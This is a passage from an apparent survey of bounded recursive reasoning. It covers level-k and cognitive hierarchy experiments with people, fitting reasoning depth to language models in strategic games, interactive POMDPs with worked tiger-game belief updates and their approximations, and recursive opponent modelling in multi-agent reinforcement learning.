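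Alaoui and Penta adapted the request game mentioned earlier, which gives a bonus for asking for exactly one unit less than the other player. In their experiment, players request 11 to 20 tokens, the bonus is at least 20, and two players who request the same amount each get 10 extra. The best response to the level-0 request of 20 is 19, the best response to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11. A larger bonus doesn't change this sequence, so a player with a fixed level and fixed beliefs would still make the same request.

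Alaoui and Penta varied the size of the bonus. They also split participants into two labelled groups, by degree subject or test score, and varied which group the opponent came from. People played as if they had taken more steps when the bonus was larger and when they believed the opponent was more sophisticated. If people adjust their reasoning in this way, a level estimated from one game at one set of stakes is a poor measure of how many steps they can take.

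Friedenberg, Kets and Kneeland (2016), in *Bounded Reasoning*, argue that evidence from changing the opponent is not enough, because people might put more effort into reasoning about a stronger one. The difficulty of reasoning could then still explain every level observed. They look instead for behaviour that requires a player to think about how the other player chooses without being sure that the other is rational.

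Their example uses two games in which Bob has the same payoffs:

| | Ann picks a | Ann picks b | Ann picks c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bob picks a** | 20 | 14 | 8 |
| **Bob picks b** | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| **Bob picks c** | 0 | 16 | 16 |

Ann's payoffs have different labels in the two games. Whatever Bob does, her best option is a in the first game and c in the second. If Bob is certain that Ann is rational, he picks a in the first game and b in the second.

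Now suppose Bob thinks there is a 20% chance that Ann picks whichever option could pay her 6, because it is her lucky number. She would then pick c in the first game and b in the second. Bob still picks a in the first game, but in the second he picks c, which earns him 16 on average, compared with 14.8 for b. Finally, suppose Bob doesn't think about how Ann chooses. He then has no reason to expect her to choose differently in the two games, and his own payoffs are the same in both, so he makes the same choice twice.

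We can therefore tell from Bob's two choices which kind of reasoning he did. Friedenberg and colleagues measure a cognitive bound and a rationality bound for each person. The cognitive bound is how far the person carries the chain "she has some method, she believes I have some method" and so on. The rationality bound is how far the person carries the chain "she is rational, she believes I am rational" and so on.

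Friedenberg and colleagues applied the test to data from an earlier experiment by Kneeland. The cognitive bound was 1 for 12% of participants, 2 for 22%, 3 for 28% and at least 4 for 38%. Of the people with a rationality bound of only 1 or 2, whom the usual methods would describe as shallow, 47% had a higher cognitive bound. Among those with a cognitive bound of at least 4, just over half had a lower rationality bound. Their simulations of players who made random errors did not reproduce this pattern.

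So an inability to follow the chain doesn't fully explain the choices of roughly half of the apparently shallow reasoners. The true share could be higher, because someone who expects others to follow a rule that doesn't depend on payoffs, such as always taking the first option, would choose the same way in both games and look like a person who hadn't thought about the others at all.

The source of the bound matters for prediction. Suppose Bob always does better by going right. Ann gets 10 from "up" if he goes left and 0 if he goes right. "Down" gives her 10 if he goes right and some amount x, less than 10, if he goes left. If Ann is certain that Bob is rational, she picks down whatever x is. If she thinks there is only an 80% chance that he will go right, up earns her 2 on average and down earns 8 + 0.2x, so she picks down when x is above −30 and up when x is below −30. She therefore looks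 like a player who reasons about Bob's rationality at x = 0 and like one who doesn't at x = −100, though neither her ability nor her opinion of Bob has changed.

Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2025) look for another belief that the standard models exclude, namely that the opponent reasons more deeply than oneself.

### Levels in a repeated game

All these experiments measure levels in single choices. That measure can't distinguish levels above 0 in one round of the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting always gives a higher payoff and so they all defect. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (Gill and Rosokha, 2026) instead defines levels over strategies for the whole repeated game.

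The data come from 394 students who each played 25 repeated games with changing partners. In each round, both players got 25 if they both defected, and 32, 40 or 48, depending on the group, if they both cooperated. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the other player got 12. After every round, the game had a 75% chance of continuing. At the start of each game, students picked one of ten strategies, such as always defecting or tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move). In the first and last games, they also estimated how many of the others had picked each strategy, and were paid for accuracy.

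A level-1 player believes the others choose evenly among the ten strategies. A level-2 player believes the others choose good responses to that even spread. Both choose a good response to their own beliefs. Gill and Rosokha allow for error by accepting beliefs and choices that come within about 11% of the ideal payoff. They set this margin so that as many people as possible fit exactly one level.

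| | First game | Last game |
|---|---|---|
| Fits level 1 only | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| Fits level 2 only | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Fits both | 34.5% | 25.6% |
| Fits neither | 30.7% | 34.1% |

The researchers would have learned much less from the students' choices without also knowing their beliefs. When cooperation paid 32, always defecting was the best response both to an even spread of strategies and to a population of defectors, so that choice fits both level 1 and level 2. One student who always defected was certain that everyone else would too, which fits level 2. Another expected half of the others to defect and half to use a harsher form of tit-for-tat, which fits neither level. Even when beliefs were included, about a third of the students in the first game fit both levels.

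Deeper reasoning did not mean more defection. Gill and Rosokha assigned students who fit both levels to the level they fit better. With that assignment, 84% of level-2 students in the first game always defected when cooperation paid 32, but none chose a strategy that begins by defecting when cooperation paid 48.

Among students who fit exactly one level, those who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of completing visual patterns were 9 percentage points more likely to be at level 2. Students were also 22 points more likely to be at level 2 in the last game than in the first. Gill and Rosokha interpret this increase as a shift towards deeper reasoning. But by the last game the students had watched 24 opponents play, so some may have learned from experience how people play rather than reasoned one step further.

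The classification has no levels above 2, so it can't show whether anyone went further. It also leaves out level 0, based on the survey's conclusion that actual level-0 players are rare or absent, though Wright and Leyton-Brown's median estimate of their share was 37%. Estimates of the share of people at each level depend heavily on which levels the researcher includes.

### Fitting levels to language models

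Researchers have started to apply the same methods to language models. For CHBench, Liu and colleagues had six models play each other in 15 two-player games for 30 rounds each. The models, which included GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, are now several generations old. Their average levels ranged from 0.66 to 1.13 in the level-k fit and from 0.44 to 1.25 in the cognitive hierarchy fit.

The language models ranked differently under the two fits. Llama came first in the level-k fit, at 1.13, but scored 0.75 in the cognitive hierarchy fit, well behind GPT-4o and Gemini. The games also distinguish poorly between levels. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a language model that defects fits levels 1, 2 and 3 equally well.

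Giving the models a record of earlier rounds raised the fitted level of all six. But the increase need not come from a longer chain of reasoning, because a model with that record can respond directly to what its opponent keeps doing. Letting each model discuss the game with a second copy of itself lowered the level for five models and raised it for DeepSeek's.

In *K-Level Reasoning*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2025) used a program outside the model to run the recursion. To choose a move at depth K, the program first asks GPT-4 to predict each other player's move at depth K − 1, which requires predictions at depth K − 2, and so on. At depth 1, the lowest in their numbering, GPT-4 chooses without predicting anyone. With five players, one decision takes five calls to GPT-4 at depth 2 and 21 at depth 3.

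Zhang and colleagues tested the method in a ten-round game against four opponents, in which each player tries to guess 0.8 of the average guess. At depth 2, the method won 65% of rounds on average across different kinds of opponent, while six other prompting methods won between 16% and 41%. On a scale taken from human guessing games, GPT-4 scored 0.25 without the method and 1.89 with it at depth 3, close to the 1.91 scored by readers of financial newspapers.

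The second figure describes GPT-4 and the program together. A person who reaches two steps has decided to ask what the others are thinking. Here the program makes that decision and sets how many times to ask, and GPT-4 gives a sensible answer at each step.

### Games that can tell the levels apart

Measuring depth from actions only works if different depths lead to different actions. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) call a game level-K distinguishable if no two levels from 0 to K choose the same action.

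In their example, two players each claim part of a pool of items. If the claims total no more than the pool, both players get what they claimed. Otherwise, neither gets anything. Suppose there are five peppers and a level-0 player claims three. A level-1 player expects that claim and takes the remaining two. A level-2 player expects a claim of two and therefore claims three. An observer who sees a claim of three can't tell whether the player is at level 0 and hasn't thought about the opponent, or is at level 2 and has thought two steps ahead.

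The example is a simplified form of a negotiation game that Zhang, Mao and colleagues used. They scored that game by who did better, so their figure of 1.89 doesn't depend on it. But the same problem arises in any game with finitely many options, because the sequence of best responses must eventually repeat. In matching pennies, for example, Ann shows heads at level 0 and again at level 4.

Zhang and Sarkar solved this by building games with long sequences of best responses. In one, five players sit in a ring, and each picks a number from 1 to 20 and receives it as a payoff. Players get a bonus of 10 if their number is exactly three below that of the neighbour on their left, and 3 if it is exactly seven above that of the neighbour on their right. Starting from 20, the best responses are 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13 and then 20 again, so each number matches one level from 0 to 9. The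 sequence jumps upwards twice before it repeats, so a model can't get it right by subtracting three every time. Because the games are new, a model is also less likely to be repeating a textbook answer.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B on this game and three adapted ones, against opponents at levels 0 to 9. When the prompt described the opponent's level, DeepSeek, Gemma and Qwen chose exactly the right action in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Sonnet did so in 41% to 54% of trials but was within one level at least 91% of the time. Beyond level 4 it usually stopped one step short, though each best response it worked out was correct.

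Working out the opponent's level was much harder for the models when Zhang and Sarkar gave them 30 of the opponent's past moves instead of a description. Even with the least noisy moves, accuracy ranged from less than 3% in a game of dividing a sum to 81–91% in a version of the token-request game.

One error in the token game makes the models' choices hard to interpret, as in human experiments. When the correct answer was ten steps deep, the models identified the opponent almost perfectly in their written reasoning, but then submitted 70, the level-0 choice, in 64 of 80 trials. Anyone fitting levels to the choices alone would have placed these models at level 0.

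A fitted level is the depth of the stepwise rule that best reproduces a model's choices, given an assumed level-0 rule, a set of games and a prompt. It can help predict the model's choices in similar conditions, but it is poor evidence of the most the model could do. When told how deep the opponent was, the four newer models could follow chains of many steps, although Gemma tended to fail at nine and ten. This is weak evidence of how far any of them would go without that information. In Costa-Gomes and Crawford's guessing games, according to a replication that Zhang and Sarkar cite, models tuned for reasoning came out near level 3, while people averaged fewer than two steps.

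Teo argues that different things limit a person and a language model even when both have the same fitted level. People stop early because of working memory, attention, emotion and time pressure. In well-known games, on this view, a language model can avoid those limits by retrieving the standard solution from its training data. A model that reasons step by step is limited by its computing budget, the length of text it can handle and its training data. Teo predicts that such a model's errors should shrink with more computation, jump when the text gets too long and stay the same whether or not the opponent has a name. Teo also expects people to deviate more from the standard solution when they play against identifiable individuals.

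Teo proposes tests of these predictions but reports no experiments. The retrieval part of the argument is hard to reconcile with GPT-4's score of 0.25 in a guessing game whose solution is common in textbooks. The part about reasoning models looks more promising, because errors such as Sonnet's missing step could come from a limit of the kind Teo describes. Giving the same model more computation would test whether it then takes the step.

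## Interactive POMDPs: planning with nested beliefs

Economists built level-k and cognitive hierarchy models mainly for players who know the game and choose once or a few times. A robot or trading program usually has to act many times with incomplete information, while other agents do the same. Interactive POMDPs (I-POMDPs) apply truncation to this problem. An I-POMDP agent assigns probabilities to both the physical state of the world and possible models of the other agents, and updates these probabilities after every observation.

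### Planning when the state is hidden

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) describes a single agent that can't directly see the state of the world. It consists of sets of states, actions and observations, along with three functions. The transition function T gives the probability of each next state after an action, the observation function O gives the probability of each observation, and the reward function R gives the payoff.

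The agent's belief b is a probability distribution over the states. After taking action a and observing o, the agent updates it to

b′(s′) = β O(o | s′, a) Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s).

The sum gives the predicted probabilities of the new state from the old belief. The factor O then adjusts them for the observation, and β rescales the results so that they add up to one. The belief contains everything in the agent's history that is relevant to its choice, so a plan only needs an action for each belief.

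The usual example is the tiger game. Ann faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. She gains 10 if she opens the prize door and loses 100 if she opens the tiger's door. She can also listen, which loses her 1 and lets her hear a growl that comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time. If p is her probability that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door earns her 10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100 on average. On her last turn, this beats listening only if p is above 0.9.

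Ann starts at p = 0.5, where opening either door would lose her 45 on average. She listens and hears a growl on the left, which raises p to 0.85. Opening the right door would still lose her 6.5 on average, so she listens again. A second growl on the left raises p to 0.97, and opening the right door is now worth 6.7. If the second growl comes from the right instead, the two growls cancel out and p returns to 0.5.

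With one turn left, the value of Ann's belief is the highest of three straight lines: 110p − 100 for opening the right door, 10 − 110p for opening the left door, and −1 for listening. With more turns left, each line represents a whole plan, such as "listen, open the right door if the growl comes from the left, and otherwise listen again". The expected payoff of any fixed plan is still a straight line in p, so the value function is always piecewise linear and convex (made of straight pieces whose slope increases with p), and a planner can store it as a list of lines.

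### Making the other agent part of the state

Suppose Bob plays beside Ann, with the same payoffs. If either of them opens a door, the tiger's position is redrawn at random before the next turn. Bob's choices don't affect Ann's payoff directly, but if he opens a door, what she has heard so far no longer helps her locate the tiger. She hears a creak from the left, a creak from the right or silence, which correctly indicates what he did 90% of the time.

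Ann could treat Bob as noise, for example by assuming that each door opens by itself with probability 0.1 on every turn. But those probabilities would stay the same however much she learned about him. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi instead define an interactive state, which is a pair (s, m) made up of a physical state s and a model m of the other agent. Ann's belief is a joint distribution over these pairs. The models can be of two kinds:

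- A subintentional model predicts Bob's actions without attributing beliefs or goals to him. It might give every action the same probability, or assume that he acts with fixed frequencies that Ann has to estimate.
- An intentional model attributes a belief and preferences to Bob and assumes that he chooses the best action given both. This is a type in Harsanyi's sense.

Two assumptions apply to both kinds. Ann can't observe Bob's model directly, so she has to infer it from the effects of his actions. She also can't change it directly, so she can influence his beliefs only by doing something whose effects he will observe.

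An I-POMDP represents the situation from one agent's point of view, whereas in a decentralised POMDP a central planner works out a joint plan for a team with a shared reward and gives each member their part. Ann can therefore use an I-POMDP when facing a rival or a stranger, without any prior agreement.

### Building the levels from the bottom

If Bob's model includes beliefs about Ann's model, which includes beliefs about his, the regress is back. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi note that with infinite nesting a program can generally only approach the correct belief update and the best plan, without ever finishing. They therefore define a finitely nested version, starting from the bottom:

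- A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical state and treats everyone else as noise. Its problem is an ordinary POMDP.
- A level-1 agent has beliefs about the physical state and about the other agent's level-0 models.
- A level-2 agent has beliefs about the physical state and about the other agent's models up to level 1, and so on.

Subintentional models are allowed at every level. The numbering differs from the economists' numbering because a level-0 agent here already plans as well as it can. If it models other agents' behaviour as uniformly random noise, it corresponds to a level-1 player in the level-k model, with the noise assumption taking the place of the level-0 rule.

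In this definition, an agent can spread its belief over all the levels below its own, as in the cognitive hierarchy. Later papers often allow only the level immediately below, as in level-k. Either way, the agent starts with a prior over models of the other agent and revises it during play, much as players do in Lin and Palfrey's dynamic cognitive hierarchy.

### One step of a nested belief update

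Ann has to update her belief about the tiger and her belief about Bob together. Let a stand for the pair of actions that they take, and a_B for Bob's part of it. The new probability of state s′ and model m′ is

b′(s′, m′) = β Σ_{s,m} b(s, m) Σ_{a_B} Pr(a_B | m) T(s′ | s, a) O_A(o_A | s′, a) Σ_{o_B} O_B(o_B | s′, a) [m becomes m′],

where the square bracket equals 1 if a Bob with model m who does a_B and observes o_B ends up with model m′, and 0 otherwise. In words, Ann goes through four steps:

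1. She predicts Bob's action from each model of him, which for an intentional model means solving his planning problem.
2. She predicts how the physical state changes, given both actions.
3. She predicts what Bob will observe and updates his belief inside her own.
4. She weighs each combination by how likely it made her own observation.

If Bob has beliefs about Ann's beliefs, the third step requires another nested update one level down. The recursion ends at level 0 with the ordinary POMDP formula.

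Suppose Ann is at level 1 in one step of the two-agent tiger game. She has no idea where the tiger is and knows that Bob has no idea either. She listens and hears a growl on the left but no creak.

A Bob who gives each side a probability of 0.5 does best to listen, so Ann predicts that he listened and that the tiger stayed where it was. Bob will have heard a growl too, and his probability for the left is now either 0.85 or 0.15. If the tiger is on the left, which Ann thinks has a probability of 0.5, he heard it there with probability 0.85. She therefore gives 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425 to the case in which the tiger is on the left and Bob leans left. Her own observation has a probability of 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765 if the tiger is on the left and 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135 if it is on the right. Multiplying and rescaling gives the last column:

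| Tiger | Bob's probability for the left | Ann's prediction | Probability of what Ann heard | Ann's new belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.765 | 0.7225 |
| Left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.765 | 0.1275 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.135 | 0.0225 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.135 | 0.1275 |

Ann now assigns probability 0.85 to the tiger being on the left, just as she would if she were alone. She also assigns probability 0.745 to Bob thinking that the tiger is more likely on the left, although she has no direct evidence of what he heard. The growl she heard is evidence about the tiger's position, which affects what Bob is likely to have heard.

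This becomes useful on the next turn. Suppose both listen again. Wherever the tiger is, Bob's two growls agree with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, and when they agree he is 97% sure of its position. If he opens a door whenever he is more than 90% sure, Ann should expect him to open one with probability 0.745, even if her own two growls conflicted and she has learned nothing about the tiger. If she treated Bob as noise, she would still put that probability at 0.2.

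### What the extra modelling is worth

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compared a level-1 agent with one that treats Bob as noise. They derived the noise from the tiger game. If Ann knows nothing about Bob's belief, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Bob opens the left door if his belief is below 0.1 and the right door if it is above 0.9, so he has a 10% chance of opening each door.

With one turn to play, the two agents expect the same payoff, because nothing Bob does can affect Ann before the game ends. With two turns, the level-1 agent expects more, because it recognises that Bob will plan differently on his last turn. With three turns, it also benefits from tracking Bob's belief. For example, after one round of listening in which Ann hears a growl on the left and no creak, she predicts that Bob will listen again with probability 0.966, compared with 0.8 in the noise model.

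The level-1 agent also makes better use of creaks. If Ann hears one, Bob has probably opened a door and reset the tiger's position. He then needs to listen before he opens another, so she can expect two undisturbed turns. Two growls from the same side during those turns are enough for her to open the opposite door, even if they contradict what she believed at the start.

These payoffs are what Ann expects, assuming her prior describes Bob correctly. They show that a richer model is worth having if it is accurate, but they do not measure how much Ann would lose if Bob were a different kind of agent. If Bob reasons more deeply than her models allow, he could behave in ways she fails to predict.

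### What carries over from POMDPs, and the cost

Ann's nested belief still summarises her whole history, and her value function is still piecewise linear and convex. A standard way to calculate that function is value iteration. It starts with a guess at the value U of every belief and repeatedly applies

U(b) = max_a [ expected reward of a + γ Σ_o Pr(o | a, b) U(b′) ],

where γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi prove that for a finitely nested I-POMDP this converges to a single solution from any starting guess, and that every round reduces the largest error at least by the factor γ. Suppose rewards never exceed 100 in size, γ is 0.9 and every value starts at zero. The largest error is then at most 1,000 at the start and below 1 after 66 rounds.

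The solution is a fixed point because the values stay the same when Ann recalculates them against the models of Bob she already has. Unlike in a Nash equilibrium, Bob's actual strategy doesn't have to match any of those models, and he doesn't have to respond optimally to Ann's strategy. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi did not determine when such agents would reach equilibrium.

The main obstacle is computation, which grows roughly as M^l for M models at each of l levels. With ten models per level, Ann at level 3 considers ten level-2 models of Bob. Each of these contains ten level-1 models of Ann, and each of those contains ten level-0 models of Bob. Ann must therefore solve 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 planning problems before her own. At one second each, they would take about 19 minutes. A fourth level would raise the number to 11,110 and the time to just over three hours.

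One second is optimistic, because even a single POMDP can be extremely hard to solve. With a finite number of turns, the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. With infinitely many turns, it is undecidable, so no program can solve every case. Truncation removes the infinite regress but leaves this difficulty at every level, including the lowest.

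Nested beliefs are also hard to write down. Ann's level-0 belief about the tiger is one number. Her level-1 belief includes a curve showing how likely she thinks each value of Bob's number is. At level 2, she needs a distribution over all the curves Bob might have, and no fixed number of parameters can describe every curve. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2009), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, conclude that a program has to restrict the shapes of the curves it considers from level 2 onwards.

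### Grouping models that behave alike

Some of this work is unnecessary, because Ann only needs to tell two models of Bob apart if they lead to different behaviour. On the last turn of the tiger game, Bob could have infinitely many beliefs but has only three possible actions. Ann can therefore sort his beliefs into three groups, in which his probability that the tiger is on the left is below 0.1, between 0.1 and 0.9, or above 0.9. Rathnasabapathy, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2006) used this idea to turn the infinite set of interactive states into a finite one and compute a complete optimal solution for the two-agent tiger game. The grouping loses no accuracy, but the planner has to work out how the models behave before it can group them, and longer games need more groups.

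### Sampling beliefs

Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz's interactive particle filter approximates Ann's belief with a limited number of samples, called particles. Each particle is one possible interactive state, such as "the tiger is on the left and Bob's belief is 0.5". At deeper levels, Bob's belief inside each particle is itself a set of particles.

We can apply the method to the same step of the tiger game with just two particles, one for each position of the tiger, both with Bob's belief at 0.5. The filter solves Bob's problem in each particle and finds that he listens. It then splits each particle in two, because he may hear a growl on either side. These four particles are the rows of the table above, and weighting them by both players' observations gives exactly the probabilities in the last column.

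The error comes from the final step, where the filter draws two new particles at random according to those weights, to keep their number from growing every turn. Two particles can only represent a probability of 0, 0.5 or 1 that the tiger is on the left. There is a 72% chance that both will have it there, which would leave Ann certain when her belief should be 0.85. With thousands of particles, such errors become small.

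Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz compared the time for one belief update with that of a simpler method, which evaluates the belief at regularly spaced points. With 1,000 particles or points in the tiger game, the times were:

| | Particle filter | Regular grid |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0.33 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Level 2 | 11 min 41 s | 77 min 3 s |

The computer was a Pentium IV, so the absolute times are out of date, and the slowdown between levels matters more. The second level made the particle filter about 2,100 times slower, because each of the 1,000 particles contained 1,000 more, making a million nested particles.

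For level 1, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz also derived a limit on how much payoff the approximation can lose. With 1,000 particles and three turns of the tiger game, the limit is 77.6, while the largest possible loss is 298. The largest loss they observed was 2.8, so the limit is very loose. They found no useful limit for deeper levels, where a slight error in Bob's sampled belief can change the action Ann predicts for him, and her best response to the wrong action may be the worst response to the right one.

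The particle filter doesn't reduce the number of possible futures. In the tiger game, Ann has three actions and can hear six combinations of growls and creaks, so each belief can lead to 18 others on the next turn and to more than 100,000 after four turns. The program ran out of memory when it planned more than four turns ahead. When it considered only a random sample of future observations, it could plan seven turns ahead in about 12 minutes, though the sample may leave out a rare but important observation. In a larger problem with 36 physical states, in which a drone searches for a moving target, planning four turns ahead took two hours even with sampling.

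### Planning for selected beliefs

Point-based methods simplify the value function instead of the belief. They choose a limited set of beliefs and keep only the plans, each a line in the value function, that are best for at least one of those beliefs. *Anytime Point Based Approximations for Interactive POMDPs* (Perez Barrenechea, 2007) and *Generalized Point Based Value Iteration for Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Perez, 2008) adapted this approach to nested beliefs by also solving the other agents' models recursively.

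The choice of points determines which good actions the planner can miss. Suppose it plans for the last turn of the single-agent tiger game using the beliefs 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Listening is best at all three, so the planner discards both lines for opening a door. If Ann later reaches 0.95, her plan will be to listen and lose 1, when opening the right door would earn her 4.5 on average. In an I-POMDP, the points also have to cover her possible beliefs about Bob, which makes such gaps harder to avoid. The advantage of using points is that the planner can do the work in advance for many starting beliefs, while Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz's sampling method plans from one known starting belief.

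### Learning which hypotheses to consider

Most of the hypotheses a nested reasoner could consider don't fit what it has seen. In *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning*, Jha, Le and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to suggest the few that might. Each level has its own goal-recognition network, trained on simulated behaviour. The planner then checks the suggestions with the full I-POMDP model and weights them by how well they explain the observed actions. The inference is called "amortised" because most of the computation happens once, during training, instead of every time the agent makes an inference.

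In one test, a level-0 builder wanted to put two of ten blocks next to each other. A level-1 agent was trying either to help or to hinder the builder, and had to infer which blocks the builder wanted. A level-2 observer watched both and had to infer whether the level-1 agent was trying to help or hinder. The 45 possible pairs and two possible intentions gave 90 hypotheses. Using only six hypotheses, the method was about as accurate as a program that checked all 90. The network that suggested pairs was right only about 17% of the time on its own, but this was enough because the full model could reject bad suggestions. Accuracy was much lower when the suggestions were random.

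In the other test, three simulated cars met at a junction, and the program had to predict each driver's next action, including honking to warn a driver who seemed not to have noticed another car. Using nine of 72 hypotheses, it came close to the exact method. It still outperformed the other approximations with four cars and with an inattentive driver, neither of which was in the training data.

A planner that uses this method can miss the correct answer if the network never suggests it, and the networks need training for each new domain. Jha and colleagues generated the agents' behaviour with the same kind of I-POMDP model that they used to interpret it. Their results therefore show that the shortcut closely reproduces the exact calculation up to level 2, but not whether that calculation describes real drivers.

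All these methods depend on the initial list of models. Chen, Doshi and colleagues point out in *Incorporating Inference into Online Planning in Multiagent Settings* that planners limit this list arbitrarily and may exclude the true model. Better sampling can't correct this omission, because no observation can raise a probability of zero. Their algorithm changes the list as data from the interaction come in.

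### Scaling up

Adding agents makes the problem harder, much as adding levels does. With K other agents, N particles per level and l levels, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz's method may have to solve on the order of (KN)^l models, or about a million for ten other agents, 100 particles and two levels. In simulations of agents fighting wildfires, Shah (2019) had each agent model only a sample of its neighbours and extrapolate to the rest. This works best if the neighbours are fairly similar.

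Another approach is Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the most promising actions. Schwartz extended it to I-POMDPs in *Towards Scalable and Robust Decision Making in Partially Observable, Multi-Agent Systems*. Single-agent tree-search solvers are still improving. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026) combines tree search with a neural network that compresses beliefs, and outperforms earlier planners by a wide margin on the two test problems with the most complex beliefs. Faster single-agent solvers could reduce the time needed to solve each POMDP at the bottom of an I-POMDP, but they would not reduce the number of POMDPs.

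Some recent systems keep the interactive state but drop much of the exact calculation. *ToMCAT* (2025) uses one neural network to predict teammates' behavior and another to generate plans for the team. Its models of teammates can be any representation of their private information, so they need not contain nested beliefs. *AutoToM* (2025) uses interactive states to answer questions about what one person thinks another believes. A 2026 overview, *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind*, describes building this kind of recursion into language models as an unsolved problem.

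### Training one level at a time

*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) uses the levels of an I-POMDP as a training schedule for agents that learn by trial and error, without computing nested beliefs at all. The setting is a version of the cooking game Overcooked, in which two players have to make one of three salads. Each salad needs an ingredient from each player's side of the kitchen, and the players can't talk.

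The level-0 agents follow fixed, hand-designed policies and ignore their partner. Biswas and colleagues train level-1 agents alongside a selection of these, so the level-1 agents must learn to adapt to whichever partner they get. They then freeze the level-1 agents and train a level-2 agent alongside them. A neural network summarises what the level-2 agent has seen so far, and this summary replaces an explicit belief about the partner.

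Level-1 agents usually waited to see which salad their partner was making. The level-2 agent learned that its partners wait, so it committed first in about 80% of episodes. When partners differed in which salads they could make, it learned to pick up one ingredient and watch how the partner reacted. This is like listening in the tiger game, except that the hidden fact is about the partner.

The level-2 agent succeeded 82% of the time with level-1 partners it had not met in training, compared with 63% for the same network trained only with level-0 partners. Five other designs also improved with nested training, from 35–56% to 68–92%. So the benefit comes more from the training schedule than from any particular network. But some advantage was to be expected, because only the nested schedule included level-1 partners, the kind used in the test.

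Biswas and colleagues also trained pairs of agents together, with both adapting at once, which can lead to an equilibrium that depends on private signals. These agents succeeded every time with the partners they had trained with, but only 19% of the time with partners from other training runs. With nested training, the success rate fell by 5 to 28 percentage points when the partner was unfamiliar. The fixed bottom level helped here because it tied the agents' behaviour to something a stranger could also respond to.

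They prove that under certain conditions nested training can't produce private signals at any level. One condition is that the hand-designed policies contain no such signals. Another is that a single policy can do as well with every partner as if it had known from the start who the partner was. That condition is hard to meet when identifying the partner takes time, and the success rates below 100% suggest that the trained agents didn't fully meet it.

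In a study with 25 people, teams that included the level-2 agent completed 79.6% of episodes, compared with 52.0% for teams with PACE, one of the other five designs. The level-2 agent also improved over the course of a round, while PACE did not. PACE had its original training, so the study doesn't separate the effect of nesting from differences in design. But in the simulations, PACE with nested training did about as well as the level-2 agent, which suggests that nesting accounts for much of the gap. The people may not have been reasoning at level 1, though. An agent trained with partners who adapt could do better with people simply because people adapt, whether or not they think about what the agent is thinking.

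## Recursive reasoning in multi-agent reinforcement learning

An I-POMDP agent has to solve a planning problem for every model it considers, and the number of problems multiplies with each level. In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), where several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, neural networks can do much of this work. An agent can learn to predict how another will react and use the prediction when improving its own behaviour. But learning is also recursive, because Ann adapts to Bob, who adapts to Ann, thousands of times. This makes it hard to tell how much of an agent's success comes from the modelling steps in its design.

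In most of these methods, each agent has two networks. The policy, π(a_i | s), gives the probability that agent i takes action a_i in state s. The critic estimates Q_i(s, a_i, a_−i), the total future reward agent i can expect if it takes a_i and the others take a_−i. Training corrects the critic using the rewards the agent receives, and shifts the policy towards actions with high estimated Q_i.

### Predicting a reaction

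MARL methods commonly assume that agents in the same state choose independently, so the probability of a pair of actions is π(a_i | s) · π(a_−i | s). Wen, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Recursive Reasoning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that such agents ignore the effect of their choices on others. Their method, PR2, uses the factorisation

π(a_i, a_−i | s) = π(a_i | s) · π(a_−i | s, a_i).

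The last factor gives the probability of the others' actions given what agent i does. The agent then improves its policy by following the gradient

∇η_i = E[ ∇log π(a_i | s) · Σ π(a_−i | s, a_i) Q_i(s, a_i, a_−i) ],

where η_i is the agent's expected total reward and the sum runs over the others' possible actions. In words, the agent makes an action more likely if it pays well after the others have reacted to it.

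The agent doesn't know the true reaction probabilities, so it uses a model of them, ρ. To derive this model, Wen and colleagues treat histories as more probable the more reward they bring agent i, and look for the policy and the ρ that best reproduce that distribution. The result is

ρ(a_−i | s, a_i) ∝ exp Q_i(s, a_i, a_−i).

This is the quantal best response from the level-k literature, but with agent i's payoffs where the opponent's should be.

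Training repeats the following loop:

1. The agents act, with some random noise, and store the state, everyone's actions, their own reward and the next state.
2. Each agent draws a random batch of stored steps. For each next state it picks its own next action, samples several reactions from ρ and averages the critic's estimates.
3. It moves the critic towards the reward plus the discounted average.
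4. It moves the policy towards actions that score well against the sampled reactions.
5. It moves ρ towards the formula above, using the updated critic.

No agent needs access to another's networks or rewards.

### What the opponent model assumes

A stag hunt shows the advantage of this. Two players who both hunt the stag get 4 each, and two who both hunt hares get 2 each. If only one hunts the stag, that player gets 1 and the other gets 3. Suppose Bob hunts the stag 40% of the time. The stag then earns Ann 2.2 on average and the hare 2.4, so an ordinary learner gradually shifts towards hunting hares. If Bob learns in the same way, both end up with 2. Under PR2's formula, Ann expects Bob to hunt the stag with probability 0.95 if she does and 0.73 if she hunts hares, so the stag is worth 3.86 to her and the hare 2.73. If Bob makes the same calculation, both end up with 4.

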